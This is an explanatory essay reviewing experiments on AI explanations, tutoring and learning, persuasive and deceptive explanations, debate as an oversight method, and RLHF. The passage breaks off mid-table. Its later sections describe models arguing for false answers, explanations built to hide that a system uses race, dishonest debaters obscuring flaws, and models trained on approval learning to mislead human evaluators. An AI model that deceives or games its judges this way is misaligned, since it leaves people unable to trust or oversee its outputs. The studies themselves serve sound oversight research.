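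The explanations helped only sometimes. The comments that Hong and Roth collected suggest that explanations worked best when they stated a criterion that also answered the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programs that give free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant correctly inferred how GPT-4 would answer when asked whether students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would answer that police work is dangerous.

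Hong and Roth also had two AI models make the predictions. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. On the questions that people answered, the AI predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A developer who tested these explanations only on AI models would have greatly overestimated how much they help people.

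### Passing without understanding

Someone who predicts a system well must have found something that correlates with its outputs, but the system may not use it. A loan officer might notice that her bank's AI rejects most online applications, and predict on that basis. If the AI actually bases its decisions on debt, and online applicants happen to have more debt this year, she will score well until that changes. Counterfactual questions can show that she has learned the wrong rule, for example if she predicts that the AI would approve a heavily indebted online applicant if he applied at a branch instead.

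Explanations can also leak the answer. If every explanation of a rejection begins with "Unfortunately", the officer can predict the verdict from the first word. Colin and colleagues prevented this by removing the heatmaps during the test. People then have to remember what they learned, which some of Hase and Bansal's students found hard, so Colin and colleagues let their own participants look back at the training examples. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that AI models can take similar shortcuts when they stand in for human readers.

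The choice of test questions also affects the results. Hong and Roth used seven kinds of follow-up question, and the change in people's accuracy ranged from −2 points for one kind to +6 for another. These differences may be partly noise, but a developer who is free to choose the questions could pick the kind that makes the explanations look best.

### Predicting a system and catching its mistakes

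Even an officer who has learned the right rule may not notice when it gives a bad result. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this problem, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The simplest version of the model used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another version used eight. Some participants could see the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same in every group.

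In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. Showing people more of a system can therefore make it harder for them to predict.

The researchers then presented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and predicted a price far too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, so they were worse at correcting the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high. For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, seeing a formula made no clear difference to how far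 people moved from the model's price.

People who couldn't see the model's formula tended to assume that it would take the odd layout into account, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. Having that low number in mind may have helped them give a more sensible price. People who knew the formula could work out the inflated prediction, and may then have kept their own price estimates close to it.

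This anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw the formula still did worse on the unusual apartments in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the layout. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between the groups largely disappeared. It was also absent in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they heard about the model. So a visible formula doesn't always make people worse at catching errors, but it didn't make them better in any of the four experiments.

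More fundamentally, people who can predict a system may still miss its mistakes, because most explanations contain information only about the system and not about the right decision. Suppose two banks in different cities use identical AI systems that reject people who recently changed jobs. In one city these people often default, and in the other they repay as reliably as anyone else. The explanations are the same at both banks, so an officer who knows nothing about local borrowers can't use the explanations to tell where the system is making mistakes.

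Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Explanations derived from a system can help people understand the system, but unless people bring some knowledge of the task, the explanations can't improve their understanding of the task or of the system's errors. In the experiments, people agreed with the AI more often when the researchers prevented them from using such knowledge. An experienced loan officer has this knowledge, so an explanation can help her find errors by showing her a reason she knows is bad. If she reads that the system rejected an applicant for changing jobs, and the file shows that the applicant left for a big promotion, she may well overrule it.

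She gets no credit for this on a prediction test. The bank could also ask her whether each verdict is right. But to score her answers, it would need to know the right decisions, and it doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

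## Quiz scores in trials of AI help with learning and work

School subjects and programming have problems with known right answers, so researchers can let people learn with an AI system, take it away, and then test what they can do alone. Trials of AI advice have rarely given people much chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 had told any participants the right answers.

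### What makes a quiz informative

A quiz score is good evidence of understanding only if people couldn't have got the same score without understanding. A loan officer who still has the explanation in front of her can copy from it, and if she also has the AI, she can use it to answer the questions.

In the first pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial with programmers, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did despite explicit warnings, and people used it on the quiz as well as on the programming. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform where they could record participants' screens. The recordings showed that people also cheated without AI, by scrolling between questions and working out answers from the code in other questions. To prevent this, they split the quiz into pages so that no question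 gave away another on the same page.

A quiz taken right after a lesson partly measures what is still fresh in memory. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested math practice in which students aimed for three correct answers in a row. More students reached three in a row with this "mastery" format, but the format by itself did not improve their performance on a later test.

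The questions also have to require more than recall. Osano notes that mathematics students often learn to state the formal definition of a limit (the value a function approaches) without being able to use it in a proof. They would get full marks on a question that asks for the definition. Students can answer even questions that seem to require applying a concept by imitation. Osano cites a 2007 study by Bergqvist, which found that students could solve most of the exam tasks it examined by copying a familiar procedure. A bank testing whether its officers understand a credit model could likewise ask them to list its factors or give them an unfamiliar credit application to work through.

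### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin's main trial had 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance programmers. They used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution if they asked.

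Participants could not use AI on the quiz that followed. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered the ideas behind Trio, what a piece of code does, and finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, to avoid penalizing small syntax errors that a web search would fix.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15% of the available points. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the work, gives a slightly wider gap in its summary, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The standardized difference was 0.74, but with 26 people per group, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

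A manager who looked only at the finished code would have concluded the opposite, because everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors while programming (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI), and some of these errors forced them to work out how Trio handles its tasks. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to debug, which is plausible, though the trial didn't test it. People without AI also said they had learned more, which was consistent with their higher quiz scores. One participant with AI admitted getting "lazy" and not reading the introduction to Trio closely.

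Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort 24 of the AI users into six styles. Four people had the AI write everything. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four started by asking questions but handed the second task to the AI, and averaged 35%. Four more kept asking the AI to check or fix their code. They took 31 minutes and averaged 24%.

The other twelve did much better. Seven asked the AI only about concepts and wrote the code themselves (65%), and three asked for code with an explanation (68%). Two let the AI write the code and then asked it what the code did (86%). These twelve averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the first twelve averaged about 33%.

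Participants chose their own style of using the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. Researchers would have to assign the styles at random to test whether asking for explanations protects learning. Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, so their scores don't show whether either group would remember anything about Trio a month later.

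### Practice with a chatbot, exam without one

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same concept as one of the practice problems.

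The trial varied only the help students had during practice. Some classes had their notes and textbook. Others also had "GPT Base", a chatbot built on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with two safeguards. Its prompt included teachers' notes on the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, and it was instructed to give hints but never the full solution.

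| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Whether GPT Base looks helpful or harmful therefore depends on whether students still have it when they are tested. With the chatbot, they scored about 14 percentage points higher than students with only books. Without it, on very similar problems, they scored about 5 points lower. (The paper describes this as a 17% reduction, meaning 17% of the textbook group's score. It is about 0.2 standard deviations.)

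Bastani and colleagues considered whether the harm came from students copying GPT Base's answers or from its mistakes teaching them bad methods. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which fits copying better. GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for one. If its mistakes had taught students bad methods, students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems it got wrong, but there was no clear sign of this for errors of reasoning. Current models rarely get high school problems wrong, so a student who copied today would score higher in practice and might learn just as little.

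GPT Tutor's safeguards removed the harm but didn't produce a benefit. Practice scores more than doubled, while the effect on exam scores was between a loss of about 3 points and a gain of about 2. One likely reason for this gap is that GPT Tutor told students whether an answer was correct, so they could keep trying, with hints, until it was. Their practice scores then reflected their final answers but not how much help they had needed. The trial introduced both safeguards together, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

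Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they hadn't.

### Tutoring trials that disagree

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in which AI tutoring raised test scores among 1,763 students at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes spent half their math lessons using Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot meant to lead students to an answer with questions. Their math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. That would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already good at math gained more.

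In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all courses the estimate was −0.29, which was not significant at the usual 5% level.

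These results may conflict less than they seem to. In Sierra Leone, teachers controlled how students used the AI. They set the goals of each lesson, wrote the opening prompts, had students work in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. Only 5% of the conversations were mainly attempts to get direct answers. The trial measured the effect of the whole lesson format, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from Gemini.

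The trial at the American university gave only some students access to a tutor built into their course. Those students became much less active on the course's online platform, by 0.90 standard deviations. They may have been using the tutor instead of doing the ordinary coursework, and the coursework may have taught them more.

The outcome measures also differed. Google paid an outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the math test, which was scored without regard to which classes had used Gemini. A final grade is harder to interpret because it often includes homework and participation as well as exams. A student who hands in less homework can get a lower grade without understanding less.

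Teachers' control over the AI may also explain a third result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Most of the tests were supervised paper exams, where students couldn't use AI. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true gain could be quite small.

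But letting students use AI however they like doesn't always hurt their learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam from a textbook, with rewards for doing well. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first. Perhaps these students had less to gain by copying the AI's answers than students with practice problems to hand in, because only the later exam counted.

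### When finished work stops being evidence

Many courses grade work that students produce outside the exam room. Osano argues that, because of generative AI, such work no longer shows whether students are competent, and that universities misdiagnose the problem when they treat it only as cheating.

A calculus lecturer doesn't need the integrals she assigns, but she gives marks for correct working because, until recently, a student who could produce it probably understood something about integration. Now the working may come from the student, an AI, or both, and it looks the same in each case. She no longer has that reason to infer competence from it, even if the student followed every rule about using AI.

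A supervised or oral exam can prevent students from using AI, but the problem Osano complains about is older than AI. Universities tested procedures because they were easy to mark, and students could always learn a procedure without understanding it. Banning AI restores these tests as a proxy for understanding, but they still have that weakness.

People had the same fear about calculators, but students' understanding of numbers survived. Osano argues that calculators were safe because students learned the basics before using them, and because a calculator could do only the arithmetic, so students still had to set up the problem and explain the result. An AI can attempt all of these steps.

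A student can still check some of what the AI produces, such as by substituting a proposed solution back into the equation, but she can't check in this way whether the equation was a sensible model of, say, a fish population. Judging that takes much of the knowledge she would have needed to write the model herself. Osano therefore recommends that students learn a skill before handing the work over, and hand over only what they can verify. Bastani and colleagues' results with GPT Base are some evidence for this, but Osano accepts that nobody knows whether students must do the work by hand to acquire the knowledge, or whether universities have just always taught it that way.

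### Knowing the questions

In most of these trials, nobody trained or selected the AI to raise test scores. GPT Base and the programmers' assistant were meant to help with the task at hand, and people took the test afterwards. The trials therefore show how AI help can affect learning, but not what would happen to the test if developers rewarded an AI for its users' scores.

An AI rewarded in this way could raise scores by teaching the subject well or by teaching the answers, which it could do without a copy of the quiz. For example, if the bank always asks its officers which factor mattered most, the AI can learn to put that factor in the first sentence and leave out everything else. Teachers judged by their students' test results have a similar incentive.

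Suppose the bank writes twenty multiple-choice questions about its credit model, each with four options. It shows ten of them, picked at random, to whoever writes the explanation and keeps the other ten secret. Officers who get no explanation answer 4 out of 10 correctly in each set. The bank then tries two explanations. One describes how the model weighs debt, income and job history. The other consists of the answers to the ten questions the writer saw, written as smooth paragraphs.

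| | Ten taught questions | Ten unseen questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Explains the model | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Supplies the answers | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The explanation that supplies the answers leads to scores three points higher on the taught questions, but the two explanations lead to equal scores across all twenty. Only the results on the unseen questions show that the explanation supplying the answers taught officers nothing they could use elsewhere.

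The bank can also correct for guessing. If an officer knows the answers to a share *u* of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest, she gets *u* + (1 − *u*)/4 of them right. A score of 4 out of 10 then means she knows 20% of the answers, and 7 out of 10 means she knows 60%. The first explanation therefore tripled the share of unseen questions whose answers officers knew, and the second did not increase it.

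One officer's scores would be too noisy for this comparison. If she had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, her scores on two sets of ten would typically differ by about 2 points through luck alone. With scores averaged over fifty officers, the typical difference would be about 0.3 points. One set might also be easier than the other, and adding officers wouldn't fix that. The bank could handle this by having the explainer write a second explanation with the two sets swapped.

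*StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school, used a similar safeguard. Tutors saw which questions a student had got wrong on a first test, but they didn't see the questions on the final test.

It also matters how much the unseen questions differ from the ones people have already seen. A loan officer who has memorized that the model rejects people with debts of 60% of income can answer an unseen question about debts of 65% without knowing why debt matters. In Oreopoulos and colleagues' experiment, adding an AI tutor to the mastery format produced a marginally significant gain on the later test, but mostly on material from an exercise students had practiced. The students may well have learned that material properly, but the gain is weaker evidence that they could apply it to something new.

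Unseen questions also become less reliable when they are reused to choose between explanations. If the bank tests a hundred explanations on the same ten secret questions and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score will come from the explanation happening to cover those ten questions. To find out how much officers learned from it, the bank has to write new questions.

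## Experiments with explanations written to persuade

A bank that keeps the explanations its officers rate highest may unintentionally select persuasive ones. Researchers can also make explanations persuasive on purpose, for instance by telling a language model to write persuasively. If they change nothing else, any difference in what readers do must come from the persuasion.

### Neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive

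In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge 20 cases each with help from GPT-4o. Half the participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold. In each task, one group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while three other groups also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. GPT-4o wrote all the explanations from the same facts, and only the last line of its instructions differed. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70% of the time.

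In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), an AI's explanations appeared on the screen word by word to encourage people to read them. The researchers hid an instruction inside one of the explanations, and 87% of participants missed it, though the researchers later decided they had hidden it too well.

Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. They also expected people's confidence to become a worse guide to whether they were right. The predictions about accuracy and confidence failed because neither measure clearly differed between the groups.

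The prediction about reliance was partly right. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but the increase was largest for neutral explanations, and only that group differed significantly from people who saw the AI's prediction alone. The increase tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language that people may have found unconvincing. The experiment doesn't show how a very persuasive but subtle explanation would affect reliance.

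Following a mostly right AI more often should by itself raise accuracy slightly, here by about 2 points for every 5 points of extra reliance. With 80 people per type of explanation, the trial had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 5 points or more, so it could easily have missed such a gain. But in an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more, which would reduce or cancel the gain.

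### Arguing for something false

GPT-4o's explanations in that trial supported what it had actually predicted. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations written to support the wrong answer. In the news part of the experiment, nearly 600 Americans rated how true each of 20 headlines seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating.

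Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason that GPT-3 generated by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because". One false headline announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" by Planned Parenthood, an American organization that provides abortions. GPT-3's explanation for why it was true described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", including a stop in Raleigh.

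A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict therefore caused most of the harm, and adding an explanation made its effect a bit over 40% larger.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this is because false claims are more novel and emotional. But the difference could also arise because someone who already leans toward the right answer has little room to move further toward it.

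People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation's logic was bad, meaning that it would not have established the verdict even if it were true. Readers can notice this flaw without knowing the facts, but a more capable model can also avoid it.

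Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, let people argue back. University students answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. With some students it argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and with others it always argued for the wrong one.

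In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about. GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's answer. The table gives the share of students who gave up the right answer.

| | GPT-4.5 had been right four times | GPT-4.5 had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
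| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students didn't become warier of a model that had been wrong every time (the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance). With feedback, they did become warier, but they also became much easier to mislead if the model had been right until then.

Other students got a one-line hint with the model's answer and no argument. Only 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Either the arguments or the back-and-forth must have caused the difference.

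Students were sometimes harder to persuade when GPT-4.5 was wrong. Their first conversation was always about a question they felt sure of. In the first two experiments, when GPT-4.5 disagreed with them in that conversation, it won them over 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, it was no more persuasive when it was right. People seem to resist false arguments by drawing on what they already know. This is a problem for explanations, because the people who need them most have the least knowledge to draw on.

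Feedback might also partly explain why persuasion had so little effect in Marusich and colleagues' trial. Their participants, unlike Danry and colleagues', saw the right answer after every case.

### Matching the outputs and hiding the reason

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) made explanations that would pass a check against a system's outputs but still mislead people about how the system worked.

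Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students what an AI system should consider when it predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit a crime. The students objected most to its using race and gender, and the two facts they most wanted it to use were previous jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a system that used race and gender and ignored those two facts.

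To explain the system, they used a program that searches for a short set of if-then rules that reproduces its outputs. They could keep race and gender out of the rules and make the program favor rules that included jail terms and missed court dates. They measured each explanation's *fidelity*, the share of defendants for whom its rules gave the same output as the system. Then they asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the system's actual rules or one of three explanations.

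| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system's actual rules | 100% | 9% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers had even warned students that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

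Fidelity didn't protect the students because it measures only whether the outputs match, and two very different rules can produce the same outputs. Suppose the bank's system rejects every applicant from one postcode and accepts all others, and the applicants from that postcode are also the only ones with debts above 40% of their income. The rule "reject anyone with debts above 40% of income" then matches the system's decision for every applicant, so its fidelity is 100%, and an officer who learned it would get full marks on a forward simulation test. But if a man from that postcode paid off his debts, the system would still reject him.

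Lakkaraju and Bastani use an example of the same kind, in which two features always have the same value, to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. They also prove that the features needn't match perfectly, as long as the features people accept carry most of the information in the features they object to, and a simple set of rules can extract it. This is often true of real data because a person's address, income and job can reveal a lot about their race.

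Counterfactual questions about an applicant's debts would expose the debt rule. Letting readers choose what to ask may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more students an interactive version that could describe how the system treats defendants of different races or genders, and only one was willing to trust the system. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that a reason is harder to hide when the reader picks the question.

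### Judges that can see the evidence

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that were given the evidence, unlike the law students, who had no way to look inside the system. The judges were 14 multimodal models, which are language models that also take images. Each judge received an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect.

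In some conditions the judge also received an explanation supporting the answer. The explanation was a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The researchers used the same 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones in every condition.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
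| Step-by-step | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications made the judges accept many more wrong answers, and adding persuasion techniques did not increase this effect on average. The judges also accepted more right answers, so their overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. A developer tracking only accuracy would hardly have noticed the increase in accepted wrong answers.

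Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general strictness. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers it rejects and *R* the share of right answers it rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

ability = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*), and strictness = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)].

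Based on the averages in the table, a plain explanation changes ability from 0.54 to 0.61 and strictness from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge and also found that judges became clearly less strict, while their ability to tell answers apart did not clearly change.

Plausible-sounding explanations led judges to accept even some wrong answers that they had labeled "definitely incorrect" without an explanation. They accepted 36% to 39% of these answers. In a separate test with easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

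The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text unrelated to the question made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations, although Luna showed the usual leniency on a second set of images. Telling judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, but it worked very well for some models and slightly backfired for another.

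We can't infer from these results how many wrong answers people would accept. Cai and colleagues asked people only whether the explanations were readable and coherent. Models can also respond to explanations very differently from people. Hong and Roth found that GPT-4's explanations helped other models predict its answers much more than they helped people. People and models may also respond differently to generic text, since placebo explanations have sometimes raised people's trust.

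The general pattern is more likely to apply to people, because separate trials with people have found parts of it. In Marusich and colleagues' trial, people followed the AI more when they got a neutral explanation, and stronger rhetoric had no further effect. In Senoner and colleagues' trial, radiologists who got heatmaps followed more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. The study is direct evidence for developers who use models as judges.

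### Giving the persuader an opponent

Everyone in these experiments heard only one side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) added an opponent. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they could not read. In a *debate*, two copies of a model with access to the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, the judge heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

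| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive, mostly by generating up to 32 versions of each and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. The judge became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. The researchers measured this with model judges, so it may not hold for people.

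For a single adviser, the decline is easy to understand. If *p* and *q* are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the adviser is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is

½ + ½(*p* − *q*).

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, the judge is right 70% of the time. A more persuasive adviser might raise them to 0.95 and 0.8, and the judge's accuracy would fall to 57.5%. If the adviser always persuades the judge, the judge is right half the time.

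In a debate the judge has to reject one side, so skills that both debaters share tend to cancel out, leaving the advantage with whichever answer is easier to defend. The debater with the right answer can quote the passage that supports it and point out what the opponent left out. When Khan and colleagues read through human judges' mistakes, they found that judges with a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer had usually failed to get the important quotes out of it. In the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had usually chosen its quotes badly.

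Judges needed the quotes because, without them, a debater could have made up a different story and the judge would have had no way to know. A program marked each quote as verified if it matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. Model judges did worse when the researchers removed the quotes and kept the arguments. They did better with the quotes alone than with both.

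Verified quotes could therefore settle a debate at the bank about what an applicant's file contains, but not one about whether he would repay the loan.

Comparing debate with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it might be in practice. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) repeats an objection from Kenton and colleagues (2024) that a judge who hears both sides will naturally do better than one who hears only the wrong side half the time. Real advisers choose which side to argue. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let a Claude model choose which answer to argue for on grade-school math problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time. A judge who simply believed the model would have done well, but only because it happened to be honest.

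They therefore measured how much more a judge believes an AI when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. In a small experiment with 100 math problems and one model judge, debate did best on this measure, and it again favored the truth more when the debaters were more persuasive. An adviser that the judge could question did worst. The adviser gained less from telling the truth than it would have if the researchers had ignored its arguments and rewarded it for agreeing with the judge's unaided answer. Asking questions seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate. In Khan and colleagues' trial, people who could question the debaters did no better than people who just read the debate.

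Debate has also failed in tests with people. Khan and colleagues cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, debates between language models did not help either.

Even a skilled, honest debater may be unable to find the mistake in an opponent's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which arose in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many claims that are very hard to check, at least one of them false. Both debaters may know that there is a flaw, but if the honest one can't locate it, the judge has no basis for deciding who is right.

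Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. To win, the prover has to pick a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the argument has a flaw that neither AI can find, the estimator can give the claims low probabilities, and the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

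The researchers prove that an honest estimator can, on average, defeat a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. But an honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't change the conclusion. A correct argument that depends on a long chain of exact steps may not be stable, in which case the judge would reject it along with the dishonest ones. The result is only theoretical so far, and the proof in an earlier version contained an error, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.

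## Experiments that train models on a judge's approval

In experiments on persuasion, researchers usually tell a model what to argue for. Training a model on people's approval can make it more persuasive without any such instruction, if persuasive answers win more approval.

### From judgments to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and to imitate examples of good answers. People then choose between two of the model's answers to the same question, and developers collect thousands of these choices.

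People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer during training, so a reward model scores the answers instead. In the standard version, if two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for the first answer gives 73%. The developers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit the choices people made.

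Finally, the answering model writes several answers to each question, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model may write kinds of answers that no person has judged.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score it gets in training. Training directly raises only the score. Sometimes the high-scoring answers are obviously bad, as in an earlier study they cite, where a summarizer learned to score well on an automatic formula by writing barely readable text. A developer who reads a few such summaries will notice the problem. The problem is harder to notice if the reward model has learned the same weaknesses that people have, because bad answers that score well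 may then fool people too.

### Wrong answers that more people approved

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a small language model, Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate study, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

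In the programming task, another model wrote programs to solve algorithm puzzles, each of which came with 34 tests on average. A pilot study showed that people checked a program with only two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the puzzle's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

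People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Training | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
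|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
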